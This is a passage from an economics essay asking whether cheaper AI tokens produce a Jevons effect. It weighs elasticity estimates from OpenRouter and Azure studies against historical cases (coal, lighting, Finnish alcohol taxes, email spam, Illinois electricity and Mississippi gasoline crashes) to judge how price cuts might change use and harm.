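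The split between 9 million and 2 million is invented, and the regression can't estimate the real one. The regression has a separate constant for each model on each day, so its estimate doesn't reflect any change shared by all of a model's sellers. If every seller halved its price and total use tripled, the estimated elasticity would not change.

Under the formal definition used by Demirer and colleagues, a Jevons effect requires total spending to rise when prices fall. They conclude that this is unlikely across the market in the short run, since the elasticity for one seller is barely above 1 and the elasticity for the market must be smaller. They leave open a larger effect over several years, because firms need time to decide how to use language models. Their introduction describes the Jevons paradox more loosely, as a rise in quantity when prices fall, which would happen at any elasticity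 above zero. Their estimate is not evidence against that rise, and they do not doubt that people will use more AI.

Demirer and two of the three original co-authors published a new version of the working paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, with the subtitle *How Firms Buy and Sell AI*. Its abstract mentions only OpenRouter data and gives no elasticity. The 1.11 figure is best treated as a preliminary estimate, as the working paper's abstract describes it.

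The working paper also has some less formal evidence on new use. The researchers tracked use of the most popular models for about 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was weaker but fast and cheap, and its launch appeared to increase total use without taking much from other models, as one would expect if low prices bring in new work. But the increase could also have come from the model being new, or from a large customer that happened to join OpenRouter in the same weeks.

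### Other evidence from OpenRouter

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) reports an elasticity of about 0.78, based on 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026. Lisk wanted to study individual models, but their prices hardly changed over time. Such changes made up only about 0.02 per cent of the price variation in the data. He therefore grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, which raised the share to about 23 per cent.

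Grouping models solved one problem but introduced a bias. If customers move from an expensive flagship model to a cheaper one by the same developer, the average price of the flagship group falls even though neither model's price has changed. Lisk used statistical methods to reduce this bias, but they depend on the assumption that the number and quality of rival products affect demand only through price and each product's position among its competitors.

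The result also depends on the assumed size of the market. Lisk had to assume how much AI use could have gone through OpenRouter but didn't, and set the total market at twice the observed use. The elasticity is 1.10 if the market is 1.5 times observed use, and 1.21 if it is 2.5 times. At three times, the model gives the implausible result that people buy more when prices rise. Lisk calls the estimated level of price sensitivity suggestive, which seems right.

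Lisk's coefficients also imply an elasticity for the platform as a whole, although the paper doesn't report one. In this type of model, if every product changes its price by the same percentage, the elasticity of total use is the price coefficient times the share of the market outside the platform. In the main version that is 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.11. The other two workable versions give 0.08 and 0.07. By this calculation, a price cut by one product mostly shifts customers between products, and an equal cut across all products would raise total use very little.

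These low figures deserve only modest weight. Lisk's regression, like Demirer and colleagues', removes whatever all products have in common in a given week, so the platform-wide response comes from the model's mathematical form and the assumed market size, not from an observed general price cut. Still, the gap between 0.11 and 0.78 shows how much switching between products can contribute to an estimate for a single product.

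*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses much more data but provides weaker evidence about the effect of price. Three of the authors work at OpenRouter and two at a16z, and they analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They relate the use of models to their effective cost, including discounts for text that a model has recently processed. But the data are observational, as the authors stress, so heavy use of cheap models could be due to their price, their quality or the number of apps that offer them.

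The study found that strong open-weight models gained users quickly after launch and kept them beyond the first weeks. It interprets this as evidence that customers were using the models for real work and not just trying them out. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend, so it benefits if people believe that demand will keep growing. The interpretation therefore calls for more caution than the token counts do.

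All three studies use the same marketplace, so they don't independently confirm one another. Much of its business comes from start-ups and software developers, who can change models easily. Large companies may respond less to price cuts. In the Azure data, even firms that used several models usually used one of them for more than 90 per cent of their work.

### Agents that use more tokens per task

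A firm might redesign its software if it expected tokens to stay cheap, but it has little reason to do so just because one seller is cheaper this week. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which this redesign makes demand for compute very sensitive to price.

In the model, a few large developers sell tokens to many firms that build AI agents. When tokens get cheaper, the agent firms produce more, and they also choose designs that use more tokens per task. For example, an agent might reason for longer, keep more text in its working memory, or call more outside tools. Total tokens are the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task, so the two responses add up:

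$$\varepsilon_{\text{tokens}} = \varepsilon_{\text{tasks}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tokens per task}}$$

Suppose the number of tasks has an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to the token price, and the number of tokens per task has an elasticity of 0.5. These values are illustrative, not Zhang and Zhang's. Neither response alone is large enough to cause a Jevons effect, but together they give an elasticity of 1.2. After a tenfold price cut, firms run 5 times as many tasks and use 3.2 times as many tokens on each. Their total token use is then about 16 times as high, and they spend about 60 per cent more.

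The number of tasks grew only fivefold in this example, so a count of tokens would greatly overstate the growth in the number of runs. Each run also uses more tokens. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake, though it may use some of the extra tokens to check its work.

Zhang and Zhang derive mathematically that total demand has an elasticity above 1, under conditions that they describe as general. They assume that agent firms have perfect information about the current state of the market, choose the best design for the prices they face, and can enter the market freely. The result also depends on heavier designs being worth their cost to customers, which a proof can't establish. Their computer simulation agrees with the mathematics, but it has the same mechanisms built in, so it isn't independent evidence that real firms behave this way.

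The mechanism is plausible, and tokens per task have been rising, but that may be partly because newer models can do longer jobs. A firm that switches from a chatbot to a coding agent may want the new capability and might have switched even at the old price. Supporting the economic model would take evidence that firms chose designs that use more tokens because the price fell on an AI model that hadn't otherwise changed. The OpenRouter estimates can't show this because they come from small price differences between sellers or products, not a lasting fall in token prices.

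### Does higher spending prove a Jevons effect?

In June 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was showing the "Jevons paradox in action". *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) observed that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while an index of total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, brought the argument to a wider audience.

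Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index measures the price of tokens, not total spending. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *AI use is exploding. So are the bills* describes it as a measure of the price per million tokens, and Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes it as an average price weighted by expenditure. The index rises when sellers raise their prices or when customers move to more expensive models. If it doubled, customers were paying about twice as much for an average token. That doesn't show how many tokens they bought or how they respond when tokens get cheaper.

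The two figures also cover different periods. The index began in December 2025, and most of the 90 per cent price fall could have happened before then. Other price measures for 2026 also disagree. According to YipitData, a company that tracks purchases through cloud services and OpenRouter, the effective price of a token fell by 6 per cent between January and the end of May. An elasticity calculated from national or industry totals would depend heavily on which of these price series the analyst chose.

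Rogelberg also reports figures from the consulting firm Bain that are more useful, because they give price and quantity for the same year. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the price of a token halved and the number used grew by 450 per cent, to 5.5 times its earlier level, so spending must have risen to 2.75 times what it was. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the elasticity was about 2.5, more than twice what Demirer and colleagues estimated for a single seller.

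That calculation assumes that nothing except the price changed. In the demand curve Q = aP^(−ε), it treats the constant *a* as fixed, when *a* stands for everything else that affects demand, including the quality of the models and the number of firms that know how to use them. Bain's figures fit any of the following combinations:

| Assumed elasticity | Growth in use from the lower price | Growth in use from everything else |
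| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | × 1.1 | × 4.8 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 3.9 |
| 1.1 | × 2.1 | × 2.6 |
| 2.5 | × 5.5 | none |

Spending is 2.75 times its earlier level in all four rows, but elasticity is above 1 only in the last two, so the rise in spending can't prove a Jevons effect.

#### What else makes spending rise

New buyers can raise total spending even if nobody responds to the price. Suppose 100 firms each use 10 million tokens at $2 per million, for a total of $2,000. The price halves, and each firm still uses 10 million tokens. In the same year, 300 other firms start using AI because their software suppliers have added it to products they already own. If each of these firms also uses 10 million tokens, total spending doubles to $4,000, even though the price elasticity of demand is zero.

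Better models and new products have a similar effect. In Lisk's data, weekly use of the leading models on OpenRouter rose from 3.23 trillion tokens to 9.89 trillion in six months, while the number of active models rose from 31 to 51. The prices of individual models barely changed, so price cuts on existing models can't explain why use tripled. Some of the new models were probably cheaper than the ones they replaced, but these data can't separate the effect of those lower prices from the effect of better quality.

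Customers may also upgrade in response to price, buying a better model they already wanted once they can afford it. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes passages making this argument from the journal version of Demirer and colleagues' paper. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. The researchers consider this consistent with firms using lower prices to buy better AI, but it is equally consistent with firms switching to each new model when it came out, regardless of price.

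Some of the growth in AI use in 2026 came from company policy. Rogelberg describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees tried to use as much AI as possible because employers such as Meta and Amazon encouraged it. Employees trying to climb a company leaderboard aren't responding to the price of tokens, especially when their employer pays. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and later capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month.

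Changes in billing make the figures even harder to interpret. According to J.P. Morgan Private Bank, many companies used to pay a fixed fee per employee for unlimited use, but providers have been moving them to token-based charges. This change raised the price of additional use from zero. A data company that counts only metered purchases would record higher spending as customers switched, even if they used less AI than before.

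None of this rules out a Jevons effect over a longer period. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who argues that most future tokens will go to work that nobody does today, such as reviewing contracts that would otherwise go unread. If so, estimates based on today's customers and uses would miss most of the response. But Levie's argument is a forecast, and such work takes time to organise even when tokens are cheap.

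Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price that American businesses on its platform paid per million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In August, the top 1 per cent of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent.

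These firms may have used more AI even though they spent less. If their average price fell by 30 per cent in August, which is a guess based on Ramp's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, they used about 29 per cent more tokens per employee. That would fit an elasticity of about 0.7. But Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall in the average price both to price cuts by developers and to customers choosing cheaper models. The share of use going to frontier models dropped from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. A company that tells its staff to use a cheaper model lowers its own average price, so an analyst can't treat that change as a price cut that the company responded to.

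OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, which would allow a better test if the model stayed the same. Kharazian says OpenAI has been taking a growing share of tokens by charging less, so some of Luna's new use probably came from rival models. To find out how much was new to the market, researchers would need usage records from before and after the cut for OpenAI and its main competitors.

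## What happened when other goods became cheaper?

When light, alcohol and mass email became cheaper, people used more of them, but harm did not grow in proportion to use. After Finland cut alcohol taxes in 2004, men's deaths from alcoholic liver disease rose at least twice as fast as the country's drinking, while violence in the Helsinki area did not rise. Email filters kept most spam away from readers even though it was cheap to send. None of these cases gives a number that applies to AI, but some of them have a record of harm from before and after the price fell, which AI still lacks.

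### Coal and the Jevons effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use. An engine that burns less coal makes power cheaper, so more businesses find it worth installing one, and he expected the extra engines to burn more coal than the better design saved. He called the belief that better engines would make a country's coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas".

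Some of his evidence came from Scottish ironworks. Between 1830 and 1863, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two thirds, yet the ironworks' total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have made about thirty times as much iron. If the fuel savings caused all of that growth, demand for iron had an elasticity of about 3 with respect to its fuel cost, which is hard to believe. Britain was building its railways in those years, and the railway companies would have bought far more iron even at the old price.

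Rising coal use fits Jevons's argument, but economic growth could also have raised coal use while efficiency slowed the rise. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) makes this point about the past century, when energy use and energy efficiency both rose a great deal. To show that greater efficiency caused the rise in energy use, a researcher would need to compare two worlds that differed only in efficiency. The same problem affects the claim that cheaper tokens caused the growth in AI spending.

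Jevons also warned that an efficient engine costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one, so some of the saving on coal is spent on the machine. His modern readers often forget this warning, which is reproduced in *Quotes, data and comments*. Switching to a cheaper AI model also has costs that offset some of the saving.

The coal example provides little evidence about how price affects harm. Jevons feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal, and he had no measure of the damage from smoke or mining accidents. In 1936, Keynes called even the argument about running out "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

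### Three centuries of light

The record for artificial light is much better. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) combines old fuel prices with estimates of how much light each kind of lamp produced to calculate the price of light itself. That price fell much faster than the price of fuel because lamps improved. Similarly, the price of an AI token at a fixed capability falls faster than the rent of a chip.

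They measured light in lumen-hours. A 100-watt incandescent bulb produces about a million of them in 100 hours.

| Britain, in pounds of the year 2000 | 1800 | 1900 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a million lumen-hours | £8,000 | £250 | £2.50 |
| Yearly income per person | £1,750 | £3,200 | £17,000 |
| Lumen-hours used per person per year | 1,100 | 255,000 | 13,000,000 |

Demand for light responded differently to price or income in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. If the price and income elasticities of demand had both been 1, the nineteenth century's 32-fold fall in price and 1.8-fold rise in income would have raised use per person almost 60-fold. It actually rose more than 200-fold. For the twentieth century, the same assumption predicts a rise of about 500-fold, but the actual rise was about 50-fold.

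To separate the effect of price from that of income, Fouquet and Pearson fitted a statistical model to each fifty-year period from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. For each year, they then averaged the results from all the periods that included it. The price elasticity of demand for lighting was about 1.2 from the late eighteenth century until the 1840s. It rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, fell below 1 around 1900, and stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest of the twentieth century. By these estimates, better lamps increased the total energy used for lighting until about 1900. After that they reduced it, although greater use of light cancelled about half of the potential saving.

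The timing fits the kinds of lighting people could buy. Gas lighting spread among richer households from the 1840s, but pipes were too expensive for many others. Kerosene lamps reached poorer households from the 1860s. Once people had enough light to work, study or socialise after dark, more light became worth buying. By 2000, the average person used the equivalent of a 100-watt bulb for about four hours a day, and fewer dark hours remained to be lit. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) describes a similar rise and fall in how strongly British demand for energy services responded to income.

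The peak of 1.7 is the least secure part of the series. For about 1850 to 1870, the model implied, absurdly, that people bought far less light as they became richer, so Fouquet and Pearson left those income estimates out. They also could not establish a stable long-run relationship between light, income and price in that period, and they acknowledge that the elasticities might be artefacts of their method. The broad fall between the two centuries is more believable because it also appears in the simple calculation.

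AI today may resemble lighting in the 1840s, in that many uses will become practical only when the price falls or access gets easier. But the price of light took more than 150 years to fall 1,000-fold, so British households had generations to buy lamps and change their habits. The price of a token from a model matching the best performance of 2023 fell that much in about two years. The study doesn't measure harm either, though it notes that gas lighting reduced the risk of fire, so more light need not have meant more fires.

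### Why most energy rebounds are smaller

Modern studies of energy use find much weaker responses than those in Victorian lighting. Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with good methods, mostly from the United States, and found that demand for driving and household electricity usually had an elasticity between 0.05 and 0.4. Most of the studies imply that people use the more efficient product more, which cancels 5 to 25 per cent of the energy saving. People also spend the saved money on other things that use energy, which brings the total to about 20 to 40 per cent.

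There is a further effect through the market. If American cars need less fuel, the world price of oil falls and drivers elsewhere buy more. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of demand and the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the amount producers sell for a 1 per cent change in price. For small changes:

$$\text{rebound through the market price} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{demand}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{demand}} + \varepsilon_{\text{supply}}}$$

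With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the rebound is 29 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues give 20 to 30 per cent as their best guess for oil. In their judgement, the total rebound would not usually exceed 60 per cent. They concede that there is hardly any evidence on whether efficiency could cause a larger rebound by leading to new inventions.

For AI, this formula implies a short-run rebound close to 100 per cent, because manufacturers can't quickly produce many more chips and the supply elasticity is therefore close to zero. If one company halves the compute it needs while chips are scarce, other users will rent most of the chips it gives up. Total compute then hardly changes, but AI output rises. This doesn't hold when chips are sitting idle, as some owners reported in November 2026.

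The low energy estimates are compatible with the high ones for early lighting because they cover months or a few years in countries where most households already had cars and electric appliances. Long-run responses are probably larger, but Gillingham and colleagues consider the available estimates of them less reliable. Responses may also be larger in poorer countries, where more demand is unmet, but the evidence is mixed. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate that the rebound for lighting in poor rural Indian households was between 50 and 200 per cent. When Gillingham and colleagues collected studies from low- and middle-income countries, however, the elasticities were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, much like those in rich countries. Many of those studies used low-quality data.

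Some apparent rebounds come from better products. In Mexico, a government programme helped households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent after a household replaced its refrigerator, and it rose after a household replaced its air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been larger and the new air conditioners quieter, and the programme also gave households money.

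### Alcohol in Finland

Finland provides the best evidence on price and harm, because its government suddenly cut alcohol taxes by an average of a third on 1 March 2004 and its registers record almost every death. *Living Alone and Alcohol-Related Mortality* (Herttua, Martikainen and colleagues, 2011) reports that shop prices fell by 28 to 36 per cent for spirits, 13 per cent for beer and 3 per cent for wine. Total consumption rose by about 10 per cent that year and stayed near the new level. *The impacts of alcohol taxes* (Roodman, 2015) puts the overall price cut at 18 per cent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5.

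The 10 per cent rise in drinking reflects two other changes as well as lower prices. From January, Finns could bring home almost unlimited alcohol from other European Union countries without paying more tax. In May, Estonia, where alcohol was much cheaper, joined the Union.

Herttua and colleagues compared alcohol-related deaths in 2000–2003 with those in 2004–2007, using a sample that covered 80 per cent of all deaths. They counted a death if the certificate listed alcohol as the underlying cause or a contributing cause. The table shows yearly deaths per 100,000 men aged 15 to 79, adjusted for age.

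| Cause of death | Men living with a partner | Men living alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All alcohol-related deaths | 72.4 to 79.4 (+10%) | 418.3 to 489.6 (+17%) |
| Liver disease | 16.1 to 20.0 (+24%) | 64.8 to 103.6 (+60%) |
| Dependence and poisoning | 10.0 to 11.8 (+18%) | 78.5 to 85.1 (+8%) |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 13.3 to 13.9 (+5%) | 87.8 to 101.4 (+15%) |
| Accidents and violence | 23.6 to 24.2 (+3%) | 113.8 to 117.2 (+3%) |

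Drinking rose by 10 per cent, deaths from liver disease rose by much more, and deaths from accidents and violence rose by less. Deaths rose by 71 per 100,000 among men living alone and by 7 per 100,000 among men with partners. That difference arose mostly because men living alone already had a far higher death rate. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, class and income, the ratio between the two groups' death rates grew by a statistically significant amount only for liver disease.

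An average can hide a large change among the heaviest users. Suppose 90 people each drink 5 litres of alcohol a year and 10 people each drink 55 litres, for a total of 1,000 litres. If the total rises by 10 per cent because everyone drinks 10 per cent more, each heavy drinker goes from 55 to 60.5 litres. If the same increase comes only from the heavy drinkers, each goes to 65 litres. Total sales are the same in both cases, but the second would probably cause many more deaths from liver disease.

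Some evidence suggests that Finland was closer to the second case. *The contribution of health policy and care to income differences* reports that heavy drinking increased after the price cut, especially among men in lower socioeconomic groups. *Mortality of Harmful Drinkers Increased after Reduction of Alcohol Prices* (2012), a study of 827 people with head injuries, found that the death rate among harmful drinkers rose after prices fell.

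Surveys from many countries seem to point the other way. Roodman cites a review that found an elasticity of 0.51 for drinking overall and only 0.28 for heavy drinking. But people may not report their drinking accurately, and Roodman gives more weight to deaths. He estimates from the strongest studies that a 1 per cent change in price changes deaths from alcohol-caused disease by 1 to 3 per cent within months. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, but a sudden increase in drinking can kill people whose livers are already badly damaged. Deaths can therefore rise quickly even if heavy drinkers increase their drinking no more than other people do.

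Comparing two periods can make an existing trend look like an effect of the price cut. *Changes in socio‐economic inequality in alcohol‐attributable mortality* (Mäkelä and Lindell, 2024) found that alcohol deaths rose among both rich and poor men between 2000 and 2007, and faster among the poor, but this trend covers the whole period and doesn't isolate the effect of the events of 2004. *An evaluation of the impact of a large reduction in alcohol prices* (Herttua, Mäkelä and Martikainen, 2009) dealt with this problem more directly by modelling monthly deaths from 1996 to 2006. After the price cut, alcohol-related deaths rose among men in their forties and among men and women aged 50 to 69, but not among people under 40. At older ages, fewer deaths from heart disease seemed to offset part of the harm, though Roodman doubts that moderate drinking protects health.

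Consumption rose after the price cut, but Herttua and others found no increase in violence between people in police records for 86 districts of the Helsinki area from 2002 to 2005.

Harm also appears to fall faster than drinking when alcohol becomes more expensive. *Fatal traumatic brain injuries during 13 years of successive alcohol tax increases* reports that in Finland from 2004 to 2016, drinking fell by 1.2 per cent a year and deaths involving brain injuries fell by 4.1 per cent. Better medical care and safer roads could explain some of that gap. Tax cuts in Denmark and Hong Kong had no clear effect on problem drinking, which Roodman attributes to price changes too small to have a clearly detectable effect.

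The importance of a small group may carry over from alcohol to AI. If a few operators cause most AI misuse, their response to price matters far more than the average customer's, and it would barely show in total token sales. The biology of liver disease has no counterpart in AI. Drinking twice as much may more than double the damage to a person's liver, but there is no general reason why a fraudster's second million messages should do more harm than the first.

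### Email spam

Sending email costs so little that a campaign can make money even if almost everyone ignores it. A sender profits when:

$$\text{cost per message} < \text{share of messages that lead to a sale} \times \text{profit per sale}$$

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured that share by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked personal computers that sent spam. Their machines joined the network and passed on its operators' instructions, but changed the links in some of the messages. Readers who clicked an advertisement for medicines reached a harmless copy of the seller's website. The researchers counted the visitors who tried to pay, without charging them.

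Over 26 days, the network sent about 350 million of these advertisements. Some 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12 million messages. The purchases would have brought in about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million messages. The researchers estimated that they had seen only about 1.5 per cent of the network's activity, which would put its total revenue from these advertisements at around $7,000 a day.

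At the time, the going rate for sending spam was reportedly just under $80 per million messages. At that rate, the campaign would have cost about $27,000 and earned $2,700, so it made sense only for someone who could send messages for far less. The researchers therefore suspected that the people running the network were also involved in selling the medicines. Those people paid very little per message, because the owners of the hijacked computers were paying for the electricity and the internet connection.

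The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of when AI-written spam would be profitable. Suppose a model writes a different 200-token message for each recipient, at $0.10 per million tokens. A million messages would then cost $20 to write, which is two and a half times what the Storm campaign earned from a million. Personalized messages would have to raise the response rate by at least the same factor to cover that cost. If the price of tokens fell tenfold, a million messages would cost $2 to write, and even a small improvement in the response rate would cover that.

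With only 28 sales, the count could easily have been 19 or 40 by chance. The study covers one network and one product, and it measures how much senders earn but doesn't estimate the harm to recipients. Its data cover the campaign at a single time, so they can't show how the volume of spam responded as sending became cheaper.

#### How filters changed the result

Receiving mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the 350 million spam messages. The researchers also checked test accounts at large email providers, where well under 1 per cent of the spam got past the filters into the inbox.

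A filter makes it more expensive to reach a reader, even when the cost of sending stays the same. If a message costs *c* to send and a share *f* gets through, the sender pays an average of *c/f* for each message that arrives. If the cost of sending falls to a tenth and better filters also cut the share that gets through to a tenth, the cost of reaching a reader doesn't change. A sender with the same budget would send ten times as many messages, but the same number would arrive. Counting messages sent would therefore show a tenfold increase in spam that readers wouldn't notice.

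Email suited this kind of defence because a large provider can install one filter for millions of people, and a message it blocks by mistake usually stays in the spam folder. But providers have to pay for the filters, and recipients still lose time and sometimes miss real messages. Where no central provider can filter the attack, as when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home and phones the victims, each target may have to arrange their own protection.

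### What decided whether harm followed price

Use rose most where people had wanted much more of a good than they could afford. In Britain, demand for light responded strongly to price until about 1900 and weakly afterwards. AI companies can measure part of this response by cutting the price of an unchanged model and recording whether existing customers use it more, but this doesn't reveal uses that nobody has tried yet. A gas company in 1840, for example, could not have learned from its accounts about the households that later bought kerosene lamps.

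The effect on harm depended on who increased their use. AI providers that run models on their own servers could compare the rates of abuse among customers who joined before and after a price cut. No provider sees what people do with open-weight models on their own hardware. Even a provider with perfect usage records would rarely learn what happened to the victims. The Finnish researchers could link each death to the person's income and living arrangements, but no comparable register exists for harm from AI.

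Who bears the harm also matters. Gillingham and colleagues point out that extra use after an efficiency gain makes society worse off only if the harm to other people exceeds the benefit to the users. People who buy more light mostly pay for it themselves. Drinkers bear much of the harm from alcohol, though their families and other road users bear some too. Almost all the harm from spam falls on others, so spammers have no reason to stop when it exceeds their profit. For AI, the type of use often shows in advance who will bear the harm. A company whose agent deletes the company's files has a strong reason to be more careful, but a fraudster doesn't, because the victims bear the losses. The size of the harm is much harder to observe, especially when victims don't know that AI was involved.

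Cheaper spam did less damage than its volume suggests because blocking a message was also very cheap. For AI, anyone can look up the price of the tokens a defender would use to check messages or code. The share of attacks that get through is harder to find out, because defenders have records of the attacks they blocked but not of those nobody noticed.

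## How long does behaviour take to follow a price change?

People often take a year or more to respond fully to a new price, and businesses that have to reorganise their work can take decades. In Illinois, households responded three times as strongly to cheaper electricity after two years as they did in the first six months. Developers can switch software that already uses AI to a new model within weeks, but most firms adopt AI much more slowly. A study that measures use soon after a price cut will usually miss part of the effect.

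### Why people don't respond at once

Economists call the time between a price change and the full change in behaviour the adjustment lag. Habit causes some of this lag. People who have always made a separate trip for every errand don't replan their week as soon as fuel prices change. Contracts cause some of it too. A company that has paid for a year of one AI service has little reason to look at a cheaper one until the year is nearly over.

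Equipment can take longer to change. When electricity gets cheaper, a household can run its air conditioner more the same day, but it may not buy a second one until next summer. Skills and the organisation of work often take longer still. An insurer that wants AI agents to handle claims has to train staff, connect the agents to its records, decide who checks their decisions and satisfy its lawyers, and cheaper tokens don't speed up any of these steps.

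Behaviour can follow a price change quickly when people don't need anything new to use more. For example, Finns drank more in the same year that alcohol taxes fell.

### Cheaper electricity in Illinois

*The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, 2020) measured how the response to a price cut grew over time. Illinois let communities hold referendums on choosing a new electricity supplier for all their residents. New suppliers could undercut ComEd, the main utility in northern Illinois, because the shale gas boom had made power cheaper while ComEd was tied to an expensive long-term contract.

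The researchers had monthly records of household electricity use from 2007 to 2014 in 768 communities, 289 of which had switched supplier. They matched each of the 289 to the five non-switching communities with the most similar use in 2008 and 2009, then compared later use. Use in the two groups had moved in parallel until the referendums, which supports the comparison. Residents who switched still got their bill from ComEd, and almost nothing on it changed except the price per unit.

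By the end of the first year, the price was 24 per cent lower than in the matched communities and use was 6.1 per cent higher. The elasticity rose from 0.09 in the first six months after the referendum to 0.27 in months 25 to 30.

The price gap narrowed in 2013, when ComEd's expensive contract expired. Its own customers then also got a price cut and began to use more electricity. To allow for this, Deryugina and colleagues fitted a second model in which use depends on past, current and future prices. It gave an elasticity of 0.08 in the first six months after a price change and 0.21 in months 19 to 24. They forecast that the elasticity would level off at 0.35 after about ten years, but this extends far beyond the period they observed and depends on the assumed shape of the response.

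Some households responded before the price changed. Electricity use rose by about 1 to 4 per cent three to five months after a referendum in places where the new price had not yet taken effect. People who know that electricity is about to get cheaper may, for example, care less about efficiency when they replace a fridge. Similarly, a software company that expects token prices to keep falling may build a product before it is profitable to run.

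The elasticity was still far below 1 after two years, so a long wait does not by itself produce a Jevons effect. An elasticity that starts above 1 can also grow. Deryugina and colleagues cite a study of borrowing in which the elasticity with respect to the interest rate rose from 1.1 in the first year to 2.9 in the third. But they also cite an appliance rebate whose effect was about the same after three years as after one.

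### Gasoline prices and road crashes

Chi, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Safer roads owing to higher gasoline prices*, examined crashes in Mississippi from 2004 to 2012. They controlled for unemployment, seat belt use, alcohol consumption, climate and the time of year, and found that crashes responded 9 to 10 months after a change in the price of gasoline. Streetsblog USA's *The High Price of Cheap Gas* (2015) puts the effect at 1.5 per cent fewer crashes per person when gasoline cost 10 per cent more.

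An earlier paper covers April 2004 to December 2010 in the same state and shows how the method works. Chi, Porter and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of gasoline price changes on traffic safety*, used police records that count each driver in a crash separately, which gave about 10,000 a month. They first looked at how crashes in each month correlated with the price of gasoline in earlier months. The correlation was negligible for prices less than nine months old and strongest, within the first 18 months, for prices a year old. They then fitted a regression with four prices in it, which in simplified form is:

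$$\ln(\text{crashes per person})_t = \beta_0 P_t + \beta_9 P_{t-9} + \beta_{12} P_{t-12} + \beta_{18} P_{t-18} + \text{controls}_t + \text{trend}_t$$

Here *P* is the inflation-adjusted price and the subscripts count months, so β₉ is the effect of the price nine months earlier. The table shows the percentage fall in crashes per person when that price was 1 per cent higher. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 per cent level the researchers used.

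| When the price applied | All drivers | Aged 15 to 23 | Aged 24 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same month | – | 0.14 | – |
| 9 months earlier | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 12 months earlier | 0.16 | – | 0.17 |
| 18 months earlier | 0.12 | – | 0.13 |

In the 2015 study, young drivers responded first, probably because they have less money. Crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19 responded both immediately and later, although the immediate effect was statistically weak. Drivers aged 25 to 34 seemed not to respond, and among those aged 75 and over the delayed effect was stronger and lasted longer than in other groups. In a university press release carried by Claims Journal (2015), Chi said that teenagers' crashes would rise within a week of a 40-cent price drop. But the crash statistics described in the release are monthly, so they can't show a response that fast.

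#### What else could explain the delay

All of Mississippi faced much the same gasoline prices, so the researchers had no comparison group like the one in Illinois. Prices peaked in the middle of 2008 and a deep recession followed, so the recession's effect on crashes could look like a delayed effect of the price. The 2013 paper points out that crashes fell from late 2008 to mid-2009, a year after prices rose, but people were also losing their jobs and driving less in those months. The regression controls for unemployment, but unemployment moved so closely with two other controls, seat belt use and alcohol sales, that the model may not have separated their effects.

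The correlation also became stronger for prices more than 18 months old. Chi and colleagues suspected this was a coincidence, because roads were getting safer while gasoline was getting more expensive. The same coincidence could have affected the correlations at 9 to 18 months, which they used to choose the lags for the regression. The regression includes a time trend, which should partly correct for this.

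The long delay is also hard to explain. According to the 2013 paper, drivers should respond to expensive gasoline immediately by making fewer trips, driving more slowly and taking the bus. Moving house or buying a more efficient car takes longer, but that doesn't explain why total crashes would hardly change for nine months. The researchers had no data on how much people drove, so they couldn't check any of these responses.

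The monthly, state-wide data may have hidden some of the immediate response. *High Frequency Evidence on the Demand for Gasoline* (Levin, Lewis and Wolak, 2017) used daily spending in individual American cities and found demand about ten times as responsive to price as recent studies with more aggregated data had suggested. The delay also varies between states. *Gasoline Prices and Traffic Crashes in Alabama, 1999–2009* (Chi, McClure and Brown) found both short-term and long-term effects on crashes, with no statistically significant difference between them.

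The evidence that crashes fall when gasoline prices rise is fairly good. The delay of 9 to 10 months is much less certain and may not apply outside Mississippi.

#### The estimate of 9,000 deaths

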